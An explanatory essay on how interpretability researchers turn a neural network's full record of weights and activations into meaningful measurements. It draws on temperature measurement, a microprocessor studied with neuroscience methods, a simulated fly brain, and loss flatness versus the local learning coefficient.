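# From Full Records to Meaningful Measurements of Neural Networks

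## What a full record of a neural network contains, and what it leaves out

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a long list of numbers, called weights, rather than on instructions that a programmer wrote. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them in small steps until the network's outputs on example data are close to the desired ones. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on neural networks. Because nobody chose the weights one by one, nobody knows in advance what method the trained network uses. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and those in the field's mechanistic branch study the computation inside the network as well as its outputs.

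Researchers who study neural networks have unusually good data. They can exactly copy a network's full record, which consists of every weight and every activation (the numbers the network computes while processing an input). From here on, a measurement means a rule that turns the full record into a smaller quantity or description meant to stand for something about the network, such as the method it uses or whether it represents a sentence as false. It is hard to tell whether a measurement captures something about the network or mostly reflects how the researcher made it.

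### A network of nine numbers

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, two neurons in a middle layer, and one output. Each middle neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant (its bias), and replaces a negative total with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the two neurons plus a bias of its own. With weights chosen by hand, network A is

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 .$$

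Nine numbers specify it completely: four weights into the middle layer (1, −1, −1, 1), two weights out of it (1, 1) and three biases, all zero. Network B has the same shape and different numbers:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2 .$$

Here are all the activations of both networks on four inputs.

| Input | A: $h_1$, $h_2$ | A: output | B: $h_1$, $h_2$ | B: output |
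|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |

The two networks agree on every row, giving 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, but they use very different methods. Network A computes the distance between the two inputs, while network B adds them up and then cancels the total when both are on. On the input (2, 0), A gives 2 and B gives 0. A reader can work out the methods because there are only nine numbers to look at, but the words "distance" and "adds up" are the reader's own and appear nowhere in the record.

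The record also allows interventions, which are experiments that deliberately change a weight or activation to see what else changes. Setting $h_1$ to zero while each network processes (0, 1) leaves A's output at 1 but drops B's to 0. In activation patching, the replacement value comes from the same network's run on another input.

### From nine numbers to a billion

Modern language models are mostly transformers, which stack many layers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list, as it grows and changes from layer to layer, is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write it as a running sum. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

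$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( a_k + m_k \right),$$

where $h_0$ is the list for the original token, $a_k$ is what the attention part of layer $k$ adds, and $m_k$ is what its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds. Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes, for every token, a set of weights over the tokens available to it, and adds in a correspondingly weighted mixture of what those tokens carry. The MLP works on one token at a time and has the form of the small networks above, with thousands of neurons in place of two. To see the adding at work, give network A a stream of three slots, the third one empty. It takes in (1, 0, 0), computes 1, and adds that to the empty slot, which leaves (1, 0, 1). The inputs are still there for later layers to use, next to the new result.

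Besides the weights, the full record of a small language model processing one page of text contains a little over a billion numbers, which would fill about two million sheets at 500 numbers per sheet. This estimate assumes a model with 32 layers, a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, 32 attention heads per layer and 16,384 neurons in each MLP. These are round figures for a model that is small by current standards. Its layers hold about 6.4 billion weights. A page of 500 words is about 700 tokens. For each token, the model computes about 262,000 residual-stream values (one list after each attention step and one after each MLP), 393,000 intermediate values for attention and 524,000 neuron activations. That makes 1.18 million numbers per token, or 826 million for the page. The attention weights between pairs of tokens add about 250 million.

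### What researchers want to know

Researchers want a full record of a neural network as a means to other goals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the field's goals as monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, modifying their internal workings, predicting how they will act in unseen situations, and extracting knowledge that they have and people lack. These goals raise the questions of which algorithm the network runs and which properties of the input it represents. Researchers call the network's representation of such a property a feature, and often take it to be a direction in the space of activations.

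The question about unseen situations is perhaps the most pressing of these in practice. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of image classifiers that identify a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it. Such a classifier looks competent on photographs of anglers with their catch, even though it works for the wrong reason. A full record contains every number behind its answers but doesn't label any of them as representing fingers.

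In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording wrote that trained networks are "fully observed" and that "we have a total description of all the involved functions", yet that neither they nor anyone they knew could explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They argued that understanding needs a short description, and that some tasks may not have one. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, do not readily compress below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people cannot understand the compressed versions either. Lillicrap and Kording concluded that science would do better to study how networks learn than what they have learned.

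Researchers have built many tools since 2019, but the gap remains, and Barez and colleagues warn that it may widen as models grow. The compression argument, however, is only a reason to doubt that a short description could do the network's whole job. A measurement can have the much narrower purpose of answering one question well, and physics has a famous example.

### Temperature, and how anyone came to trust a thermometer

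A full record of a litre of air would list a position and a velocity for each of its more than $10^{22}$ molecules. Temperature is a single number that reflects only their average kinetic energy. Yet the temperatures of two bodies are enough to predict which way heat will flow when they touch and, together with a few properties of the materials, how fast.

Lillicrap and Kording distrusted this comparison. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them, so an average loses little that matters. Brain cells may each be different, with a history going back to the animal's birth. This objection was about brains, but it seems to apply to trained weights too, since they are not interchangeable either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more hopeful. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they conjecture that people can understand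 the algorithms by which networks generalise to new data. They call this the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" and argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if it is false. For now, researchers have to examine one quantity at a time to establish whether a network has anything like a temperature.

Temperature was hard to establish as a measurable quantity. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang calls the obstacle the problem of nomic measurement in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. A scientist wants to know the temperature but can see only the height of a liquid in a tube. To infer one from the other, the scientist needs a law that links them, but can't check that law without already knowing the temperature.

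This was a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. NYU's lecture notes on the book, *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce Chang's comparison of three thermometers, all set to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to settle which was right by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and comparing the readings with the mixture's calculated temperature. Mercury came closest. But the calculation assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature. John Dalton objected that nobody had shown this, so De Luc's test relied on an assumption about as uncertain as the one he was testing.

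In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer for consistency, reasoning that two instruments of a good type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of each other. Granados Mateo (2026) points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that this showed the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals but did not prove it correct. Two types of thermometer could each pass Regnault's test and still disagree with each other, and a thermometer filled with a different gas did differ from the air thermometer by almost 3 °C near 320 °C.

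Chang argues that science got past this through what he calls epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes a related requirement in current philosophy of measurement. Results should agree across instruments, environments and models, because otherwise there is little reason to attribute them to the object rather than the apparatus.

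Someone who builds a detector for what a language model believes has no trusted detector to check it against, just as early thermometer makers had no trusted thermometer. Unlike Regnault, interpretability researchers can repeat a run exactly, change any single number in it, and build small networks in which they already know the answer.

### Six tests of a measurement

There is no agreed list of what a measurement of a network must satisfy. Six tests cover most of what researchers ask for:

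- *Invariance.* The value should not depend on arbitrary choices of description. In network A, doubling the weights into a middle neuron and halving the weight out of it changes no output, so the size of the largest weight says little about what the network does.
- *Uniqueness.* The evidence and criteria in use should single out one explanation, a property that statisticians call identifiability. If they leave several standing, the researcher has found a set of candidates.
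- *Causal role.* Changing the measured thing inside the network should change the behaviour in the way the explanation predicts.
- *Completeness.* This is the share of the behaviour that the explanation accounts for. Barez and colleagues put it at 60–80% of the variation in behaviour for a typical circuit, meaning a set of connected components picked out as responsible for a task.
- *Comparison with a null control.* The same procedure, applied to a system known to lack the thing in question, should come back empty.
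- *Usefulness.* Somebody should be able to predict, repair or control the network better with the measurement than without it.

Passing one test is little evidence of passing the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, warns that completeness tests do not prove uniqueness. A quantity that researchers can read off the activations may also have no causal role. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the refusal of harmful requests as an example. If the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, then information about refusal is present there, but the layer may not produce the refusal, since something earlier in the network might cause both the activations and the refusal. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that readers could interpret roughly half as stronger than the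 evidence allowed.

Researchers disagree about which tests should be required. Joshi and colleagues want every claim to state its causal question and the rival explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025) take a more pragmatic position and would instead judge interpretability by results on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if the task rules out explanations that would pass it and then fail on the real goal. For example, they cite detectors that failed when the data changed, which were built on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into parts. Pietro Barbiero and colleagues (2026) take a third position and base their definition of interpretability on invariance. Joshi and colleagues like this approach but worry that favouring the symmetries people can interpret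 will hide structure that matters to how the model works.

I would expect some of this to be a matter of taste, but not all of it is.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proves that three common criteria for scoring explanations that rank input features by importance can conflict. The first measures how well the importance values predict the effect of changing the inputs, the second how much of the output survives when only the top features remain, and the third how much is lost when those features are removed. Any two of these criteria rank some pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders, even with only four input features.

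### Interpretable and meaningful

An explanation is interpretable if a person can follow it and meaningful if it corresponds to something real about the network, though people often use the two words interchangeably. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes up a similar distinction from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, between plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) and faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning).

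The small networks show that an explanation can be interpretable without being meaningful. Network B adds its inputs and cancels the total when both are on. Someone who has seen only the four outputs of network A might propose that A does the same. That explanation is easy to follow and gets every row of the table right, but it is false because no neuron in A adds the inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call it behaviourally faithful, since its outputs match A's, but not explanatorily faithful, which requires the intermediate steps to match too.

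The compressed ImageNet networks are close to the opposite case. A compressed network that still sorts photographs correctly has kept something real about the original, at least about its behaviour, but nobody can read it. A single feature could also capture something real that nobody can read. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and deliberately do not require it to have a natural description in human terms. They note that most research so far has looked for concepts people readily understand.

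## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard methods for analysing brain data to the MOS 6502, a processor from the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. Engineers understand this chip completely, so they can compare the methods' results with its design. Interpretability researchers usually have no correct answer to check their results against.

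A full record of the chip's activity was also available. The Visual6502 team had dissolved the packaging of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and traced 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and the wires between them. Jonas and Kording used a simulator based on this map. It produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second on the state of every transistor and wire. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of the chip, and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the recordings cover only the start-up.

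The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. Those parts include the registers, which each hold one small number, and the arithmetic logic unit, which adds and subtracts. A two-phase clock synchronizes these steps. The arithmetic logic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this hierarchy neuroscience methods would recover.

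### From wiring to dimension reduction

The first analysis used an algorithm for finding cell types in brain tissue to sort the transistors around three of the registers by their connections. One group held stored values in step with the clock. Two groups mostly acted as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa, and another controlled how the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. These groups reflect the design, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the "types" mix up local wiring with larger circuits. An engineer can label the groups only because they already know what a register is.

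Neuroscientists often look for cells that fire more for some stimuli than for others. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared each transistor's recent spikes with the brightness of the latest pixel in Space Invaders. A few transistors had strong preferences, some for a single level of brightness. Yet none of the five examples they published is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording suspected that the preferences came from differences between stages of the game. These transistors' activity carried information about brightness that the chip didn't use there, and the difference between carrying information and using it also matters for linear probes.

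Jonas and Kording measured the correlations between 64 transistors during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, as they would be if the transistors acted independently. But when Jonas and Kording shuffled the data to make the transistors independent, the result badly mispredicted how often many transistors switch together. Recordings from real neurons also combine weak pairwise correlations with strong collective ones, and neuroscientists often hope to learn from this pattern how neurons interact. Since a chip with very simple interactions produces the same pattern, we can infer little from it about the kind of interaction that produces it.

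Jonas and Kording averaged the activity of neighbouring transistors, much as an electrode in the brain picks up many cells at once. The resulting signals looked a lot like brain waves. Each region had its own rhythms, which on the chip are by-products of the computation. They then tested these regional signals for Granger causality. One signal "Granger-causes" a second if the pasts of both together predict the second better than its own past alone. The analysis correctly found that the decoder influences the chip's status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator, where the results of arithmetic go. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. It made these mistakes even though Jonas and Kording had placed the regions over circuits whose functions they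 knew.

Dimension reduction came closest to the known design. Put the chip's activity in a table $X$ with a row for each transistor and a column for each time step. The method looks for two much smaller tables without negative entries such that

$$X \approx WH .$$

Here $H$ contains six signals over time, and $W$ records how strongly each transistor follows each signal. In Space Invaders, one signal tracked the clock, another its opposite phase, and a third whether the chip was reading or writing memory. All three are real parts of the design, but identifying them doesn't explain what the chip does on each clock tick. Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the six signals with 25 that they already knew about, and they had settled on six because that number gave the most interpretable results. The method also treats the activity as a weighted sum, although logic gates are nonlinear,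 and it cannot represent a hierarchy.

### A transistor that only one game needs

Only the removal experiment directly tested cause and effect. Jonas and Kording "removed" each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, and counted a game as working if the chip drew the game's first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

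(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) The 186 transistors in the second row implement simple functions, such as adding, that any game can use. Jonas and Kording therefore called the apparent discovery of transistors specific to Donkey Kong or Space Invaders "grossly misleading".

Suppose that one transistor carries a 1 from the lowest binary digit of a sum to the next, and that a fault blocks it. The chip still adds 1 + 2 correctly, because 01 + 10 needs no carry, but it computes 1 + 1 as 0. A game that doesn't need this carry during startup will start normally, while a game that does may crash. If only Donkey Kong needs the carry and crashes without it, the transistor will count as a "Donkey Kong transistor" in the experiment.

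*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance from its causal role, and this label conflates the two. A component is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. The removal experiment shows that the transistor is causally relevant to Donkey Kong, but the transistor's role is to carry a digit. The two descriptions lead to different predictions. If the transistor were specific to Donkey Kong, every other game should run without it. If it carries a digit, removing it should make any program that computes 1 + 1 give the wrong answer, but should not affect programs that never need the carry.

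The list of 186 also depends on the experimenters' choices. Adding a fourth game could shorten, but not lengthen, the list of transistors that only Donkey Kong needs. Forcing transistors off instead of on might produce a different list. Some of the 1,565 "unnecessary" transistors may matter after the first frame.

### Is the chip a fair test?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, some of the audience said he was attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison with the brain "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). Brains vary from one moment to the next, have many circuits that can substitute for each other, and rewire themselves as they learn. Unlike a brain, a processor also keeps its software separate from its hardware.

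Artificial neural networks fall somewhere in between. They can repeat a computation exactly, as the chip can, but training puts the "software" into the weights. Training may well produce a component specialised for one task, whereas the chip's designers did not have Donkey Kong in mind. The chip study shows that a removal experiment can make a part look specialised when it is not, and there is evidence that this happens in trained networks too. The absence of Donkey Kong transistors is not evidence that networks lack specialised parts.

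Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested removals on a network of 19 neurons that plays Space Invaders. The network averages 337 points, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections did almost no harm, but removing only its connection to itself did more harm than removing any other connection. Neuron 0 is the output for "do nothing". Another neuron excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without that inhibition, the network selects "do nothing" over the other actions and stops playing. Removing the excitatory input as well lets it play again.

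To take such combinations into account, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. For part $i$ of a system with $N$ parts, it is

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(S_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(S_\pi)\bigr],$$

where $v(S)$ is the score when only the parts in $S$ are intact, and $S_\pi$ contains the parts that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. A simplified version with just the loop and the exciting input shows how this works. Score a working player 1 and a frozen one 0. The player freezes only if the input is intact and the loop is missing. Adding the loop first changes nothing and adding it second raises the score by 1, so its value is ½. Adding the input first lowers the score by 1 and adding it second changes nothing, so its value is −½. In the actual network, too, the loop had a high positive value and the input a large negative one. Single removals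 had missed the input, because cutting it alone has no effect. But Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that even a Shapley value measures only how much a part contributes. They found out what neuron 0 does by looking at its activity and connections.

The other main objection is that better experiments might have succeeded on the chip, and Jonas and Kording agree. They would have liked to control which code the chip was running when they removed a transistor, so they could isolate one computation at a time. They also thought that someone who understood binary numbers might have found an adder by looking for one.

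More data of the same kind seems less promising, because Jonas and Kording could already watch every transistor on the chip at once. Rafael Yuste of Columbia University argues in The Atlantic's *How Brain Scientists Forgot That Brains Have Owners* that neuroscience is held back by its inability to watch whole circuits at work, and compares current methods to watching television one pixel at a time. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) instead blames the lack of a prior theory about which structures do which job. It extends the criticism to AI interpretability, including activation patching, which it describes as draping correlation maps over systems. That description is unfair to patching, which is an intervention, although a successful patch may still show only causal relevance.

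Better analysis can also help. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022), Wang and Kording returned to the chip, disturbing one transistor at a time and noting which others changed within half a clock cycle. In one stretch of recording, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs showed such an effect. They trained a transformer on the results for half of the transistors. It then identified causal pairs in the other half from undisturbed recordings alone, and did so better than Granger causality. The method must be trained on known causal relationships from the same kind of system, and it shows which transistors affect which but not what roles they play.

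### A fly brain simulated from its wiring

The results on the chip might suggest that a wiring diagram is of little use for understanding behaviour. The best evidence to the contrary comes from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons from a map of the adult fly's brain. Each neuron $i$ has a voltage $v_i$ that follows

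$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}.$$

The voltage drifts back towards its resting value, −52 millivolts, unless the recent input $g_i$ pushes it away. $T$ and $\tau$ set how fast the voltage and the input fade, respectively. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets, which changes the input of every neuron it connects to in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The neuron's predicted chemical messenger determines whether it excites or inhibits those neurons. The only free parameter is the strength of a single synapse, and the researchers took everything else from earlier work.

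In every run, stimulating the simulated sugar-sensing neurons activated a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. After Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring. In total, they tested 164 predictions against experiments, and 91% were correct.

That figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is. Many of the predictions came from a screen in which the researchers used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would extend the proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. Guessing "no" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106 types, or 87%. Excluding the screen, the model's accuracy was 84%.

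Some of the model's correct predictions would be hard to make just by reading the wiring diagram. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the simulation, silencing three inhibitory neurons let the second group activate it as well, which suggests that those three normally prevent this, though nobody had yet tested it in flies. The failures showed some of the model's limits. Simulated neurons are silent until something excites them, so the model cannot represent a neuron that works by releasing others from constant inhibition. It also leaves out neuropeptides, slower chemical signals that at least one mispredicted neuron seems to need.

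This success is compatible with the failure on the chip. A simulation built from the chip's wiring diagram also worked well enough to run the games. Shiu and colleagues used their simulation to answer narrow questions about feeding and grooming, behaviours whose sensory inputs and motor outputs biologists had already identified.

### Principles for inferring a mechanism

Hu and colleagues draw on the history of neuroscience for principles for getting from observations of an artificial network to an explanation of how it works. The chip is a good place to try these principles because we already know how it works, though the paper does not discuss it.

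| Principle | Applied to the chip |
|---|---|
| 0. Every result depends on how one measures | A different fault or another game would change the list of 186 transistors |
| 1. Treat the unit of analysis as a hypothesis | Registers and adders are more useful units than single transistors |
| 2. Separate information that is present from information the system uses | Some transistors follow pixel brightness but do not directly set it |
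| 3. Separate causal relevance from causal role | A transistor can stop Donkey Kong because it carries a digit |
| 4. Find out how the roles depend on each other | The decoder's signals determine when the arithmetic unit adds |
| 5. Look for what stays the same across versions, then reconsider the unit | Engineers can build an adder in several ways, so the adder is more stable than its parts |

Principle 3 is harder to follow in brains and language models than on the chip, because the rest of the system reacts to the damage and changes the size of the effect. When researchers suddenly silence one song region in a zebra finch, the bird's singing suffers at once because the silencing upsets other circuits downstream. The singing recovers if they destroy the region permanently. In language models, later components partly compensate for the loss of an attention head, to a degree that varies with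 the input.

Such reactions can also be useful evidence for principle 4. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on an area of the mouse brain that prepares movements. After researchers briefly silenced this area in one hemisphere, its activity pattern quickly recovered. After they silenced it in both hemispheres, the pattern did not recover before the animal had to move. These results suggest that each side can maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other.

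The principles are more useful for exposing a weak explanation than for finding a good one. To test for a causal role, a researcher must first propose an operation, and it is easy to propose "adder" for a chip that people designed. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), think that hypotheses should come from careful study of behaviour before anyone looks at neurons. He, Achterberg and colleagues, in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), recommend a similar approach for AI, using the example of a cash register. Watching one shows that it adds, but not whether it adds in decimal, binary or even Roman numerals, because the totals would be the same.

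## Flatness of the loss: a number that changes when the network's behaviour does not

Two lists of network weights can look quite different and still describe the same calculation, step for step. A measurement that passes the invariance test gives the same value for both lists. This problem is nearly the opposite of the one with the cash register's totals.

Measurement theory has a strict version of this test. In the 1940s the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales of measurement by the changes one can make to them without losing information. Lengths, for example, can all be multiplied by the same positive number, as when converting metres to feet. The philosopher Patrick Suppes later defined a statement as meaningful if no permitted change of scale alters whether it is true. By this definition, "This table is twice as long as that one" is meaningful, but "Today is twice as warm as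 yesterday" is not, since 20 °C is twice 10 °C but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Being meaningful in this sense is a narrower requirement than corresponding to something real about a network, and much easier to check.

At least two kinds of change to a network's weights should count as permitted. One is to reorder the neurons of a layer. Swapping the two middle neurons of network A, along with their weights, changes nothing except which of them has the name $h_1$, and a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings. The other is to rescale, as in doubling the weights into one of these neurons and halving the weight out of it. Neurons that replace negative totals with zero, called rectified linear units or ReLUs, satisfy

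$$\max(0, \alpha z) = \alpha \max(0, z) \quad \text{for any } \alpha > 0,$$

so any positive factor $\alpha$ works as well as 2. One popular measurement of trained networks changes drastically under rescaling.

### Flat and sharp minima

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The loss can be pictured as a landscape where each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss at that setting. A trained network lies near the bottom of a valley. The valley's bottom, or minimum, is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp otherwise. Researchers usually measure flatness with the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how steeply the valley curves in each direction. A common one-number summary is the Hessian's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries.

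Researchers hoped that flatness would explain why some networks generalise well. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) traces the idea to work in the 1990s on description length. At a flat minimum, the weights do not have to be precise, so they can be written down with a few digits each, and a network with a short description has less room to memorise chance details of its training data. A 2016 study supported this by finding that training on smaller batches of examples led to flatter minima and better generalisation.

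Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that rescaling breaks the link. Take a network with one input $x$, one middle neuron and the output $w_2 \max(0, w_1 x)$, and train it to return 1 when the input is 1. For positive weights, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2 .$$

Every pair of positive weights whose product is 1 has zero loss, and all these pairs compute the same function. At any of them the Hessian is

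$$\begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1 \\ 1 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with trace $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. At (1, 1) the trace is 2, and at (10, 0.1) it is 100.01. Adding 0.1 to $w_2$ raises the loss to 0.005 from the first point and to 0.5 from the second. Yet no input could tell the two networks apart, so they must generalise equally well.

Dinh and colleagues proved that this happens in ReLU networks generally. Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has equivalents whose largest curvature is arbitrarily high. In deep networks, rescaling can make the valley sharp in many directions at once. Two other definitions of flatness also fail. If flatness means the volume of the connected region where the loss stays below some tolerance, every minimum is infinitely flat. In the example, that region contains a strip along the whole curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$, which gets thinner as it extends to infinity but has infinite area.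 If sharpness means the highest loss within a fixed distance, one can shrink the first layer until a move of that distance can set its weights to zero, and then any network looks sharp. The one definition they could not defeat by rescaling uses the highest loss within a random subset of directions. They went on to allow any change of coordinates for the weights and concluded, as Suppes might have, that a correlation between flatness and behaviour is "meaningless if not preconditioned on the specific parametrization of the model".

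They did not dispute that, among the minima that standard training finds, flatter ones tend to generalise better. Training may rarely end up at points like (10, 0.1). Flatness can also be a good measurement of how training proceeds. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly moves the weights downhill by a step size times the slope, and it can settle into a valley only if the step size times the largest curvature is below 2. In the example, this allows step sizes up to 1 at (1, 1) but only about 0.02 at (10, 0.1), so rescaling changes how training proceeds without changing the function. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists sharpness among the coarse statistics of training that follow simple empirical laws.

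One way to repair flatness is to measure it using quantities that rescaling does not change. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) uses path values, the products of the weights along each route from input to output. The example has a single path with value $p = w_1 w_2$, so the loss becomes $\frac{1}{2}(p-1)^2$ and the curvature is 1 at both points. But this curvature also depends on the choice of coordinates, since writing $p$ as $q^3$ would make it 9.

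### An exponent in place of a curvature

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed a measurement that survives any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Around a minimum $w^*$, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero, this volume follows

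$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1},$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The whole number $m$ is usually of less interest, and when it is 1 the logarithm disappears. In terms of description length, each halving of the tolerance then costs $\lambda$ more bits. An ordinary bowl with $d$ weights has $\lambda = d/2$. If the loss does not change at all along some direction, that direction adds nothing, so networks with a lot of freedom in their weights have a lower $\lambda$.

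In the example, the weights with loss below $\epsilon$ form a strip around the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$. Its width is approximately $2\sqrt{2\epsilon}/\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$.

| | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
| Width of strip for $\epsilon = 0.0001$ | 0.02 | 0.0028 |
| Width of strip for $\epsilon = 0.000001$ | 0.002 | 0.00028 |
| Local learning coefficient | ½ | ½ |

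The strip is seven times narrower at the second point, but at both points it becomes ten times narrower when $\epsilon$ falls by a factor of 100. The proof that the exponent is invariant works the same way. Near a given point, a smooth and invertible change of coordinates multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive constants. This can change $c$, and with it the volume at any fixed tolerance, but not the exponent.

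Two networks that compute the same function can still have different LLCs. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, constructed examples with deep linear networks, which are layers of weights with no ReLUs between them, so the whole network multiplies its input by one matrix. Some weight settings that produce the same matrix leave more freedom than others, and no smooth relabelling turns one kind into the other. This is useful for interpretability because someone studying mechanisms wants a measurement that ignores relabelling but can distinguish two methods with the same outputs. A quantity that depended only on the outputs could not distinguish them.

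The theory also gives a reason to care about $\lambda$. In Bayesian statistics, which weighs all possible weight settings by how well they fit the data, a region around a minimum with loss $L$ receives more weight when

$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

is lower, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than an accurate one and a $\lambda$ that is lower by 5. With 1,000 examples the simple solution loses 10 on the first term and gains about 35 on the second, so it wins. With 10,000 examples it loses 100 and gains 46. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, worry that training could in this way favour a simple but misaligned solution over the intended one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes it as a central open question whether the theory also predicts what gradient descent selects.

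A low LLC means that a solution is simple only in the sense that this particular model can specify it easily, even if it is complicated by any other standard. Lau and colleagues describe a model with a single weight $w$ between 0 and 1 that outputs $w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ returns its input unchanged and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The lookup table has a $\lambda$ of 1/16 and the identity function has a $\lambda$ of 1/2, so the lookup table counts as simpler. Lau and colleagues suspect that LLC is closer to ordinary simplicity in real networks, but nobody has shown this.

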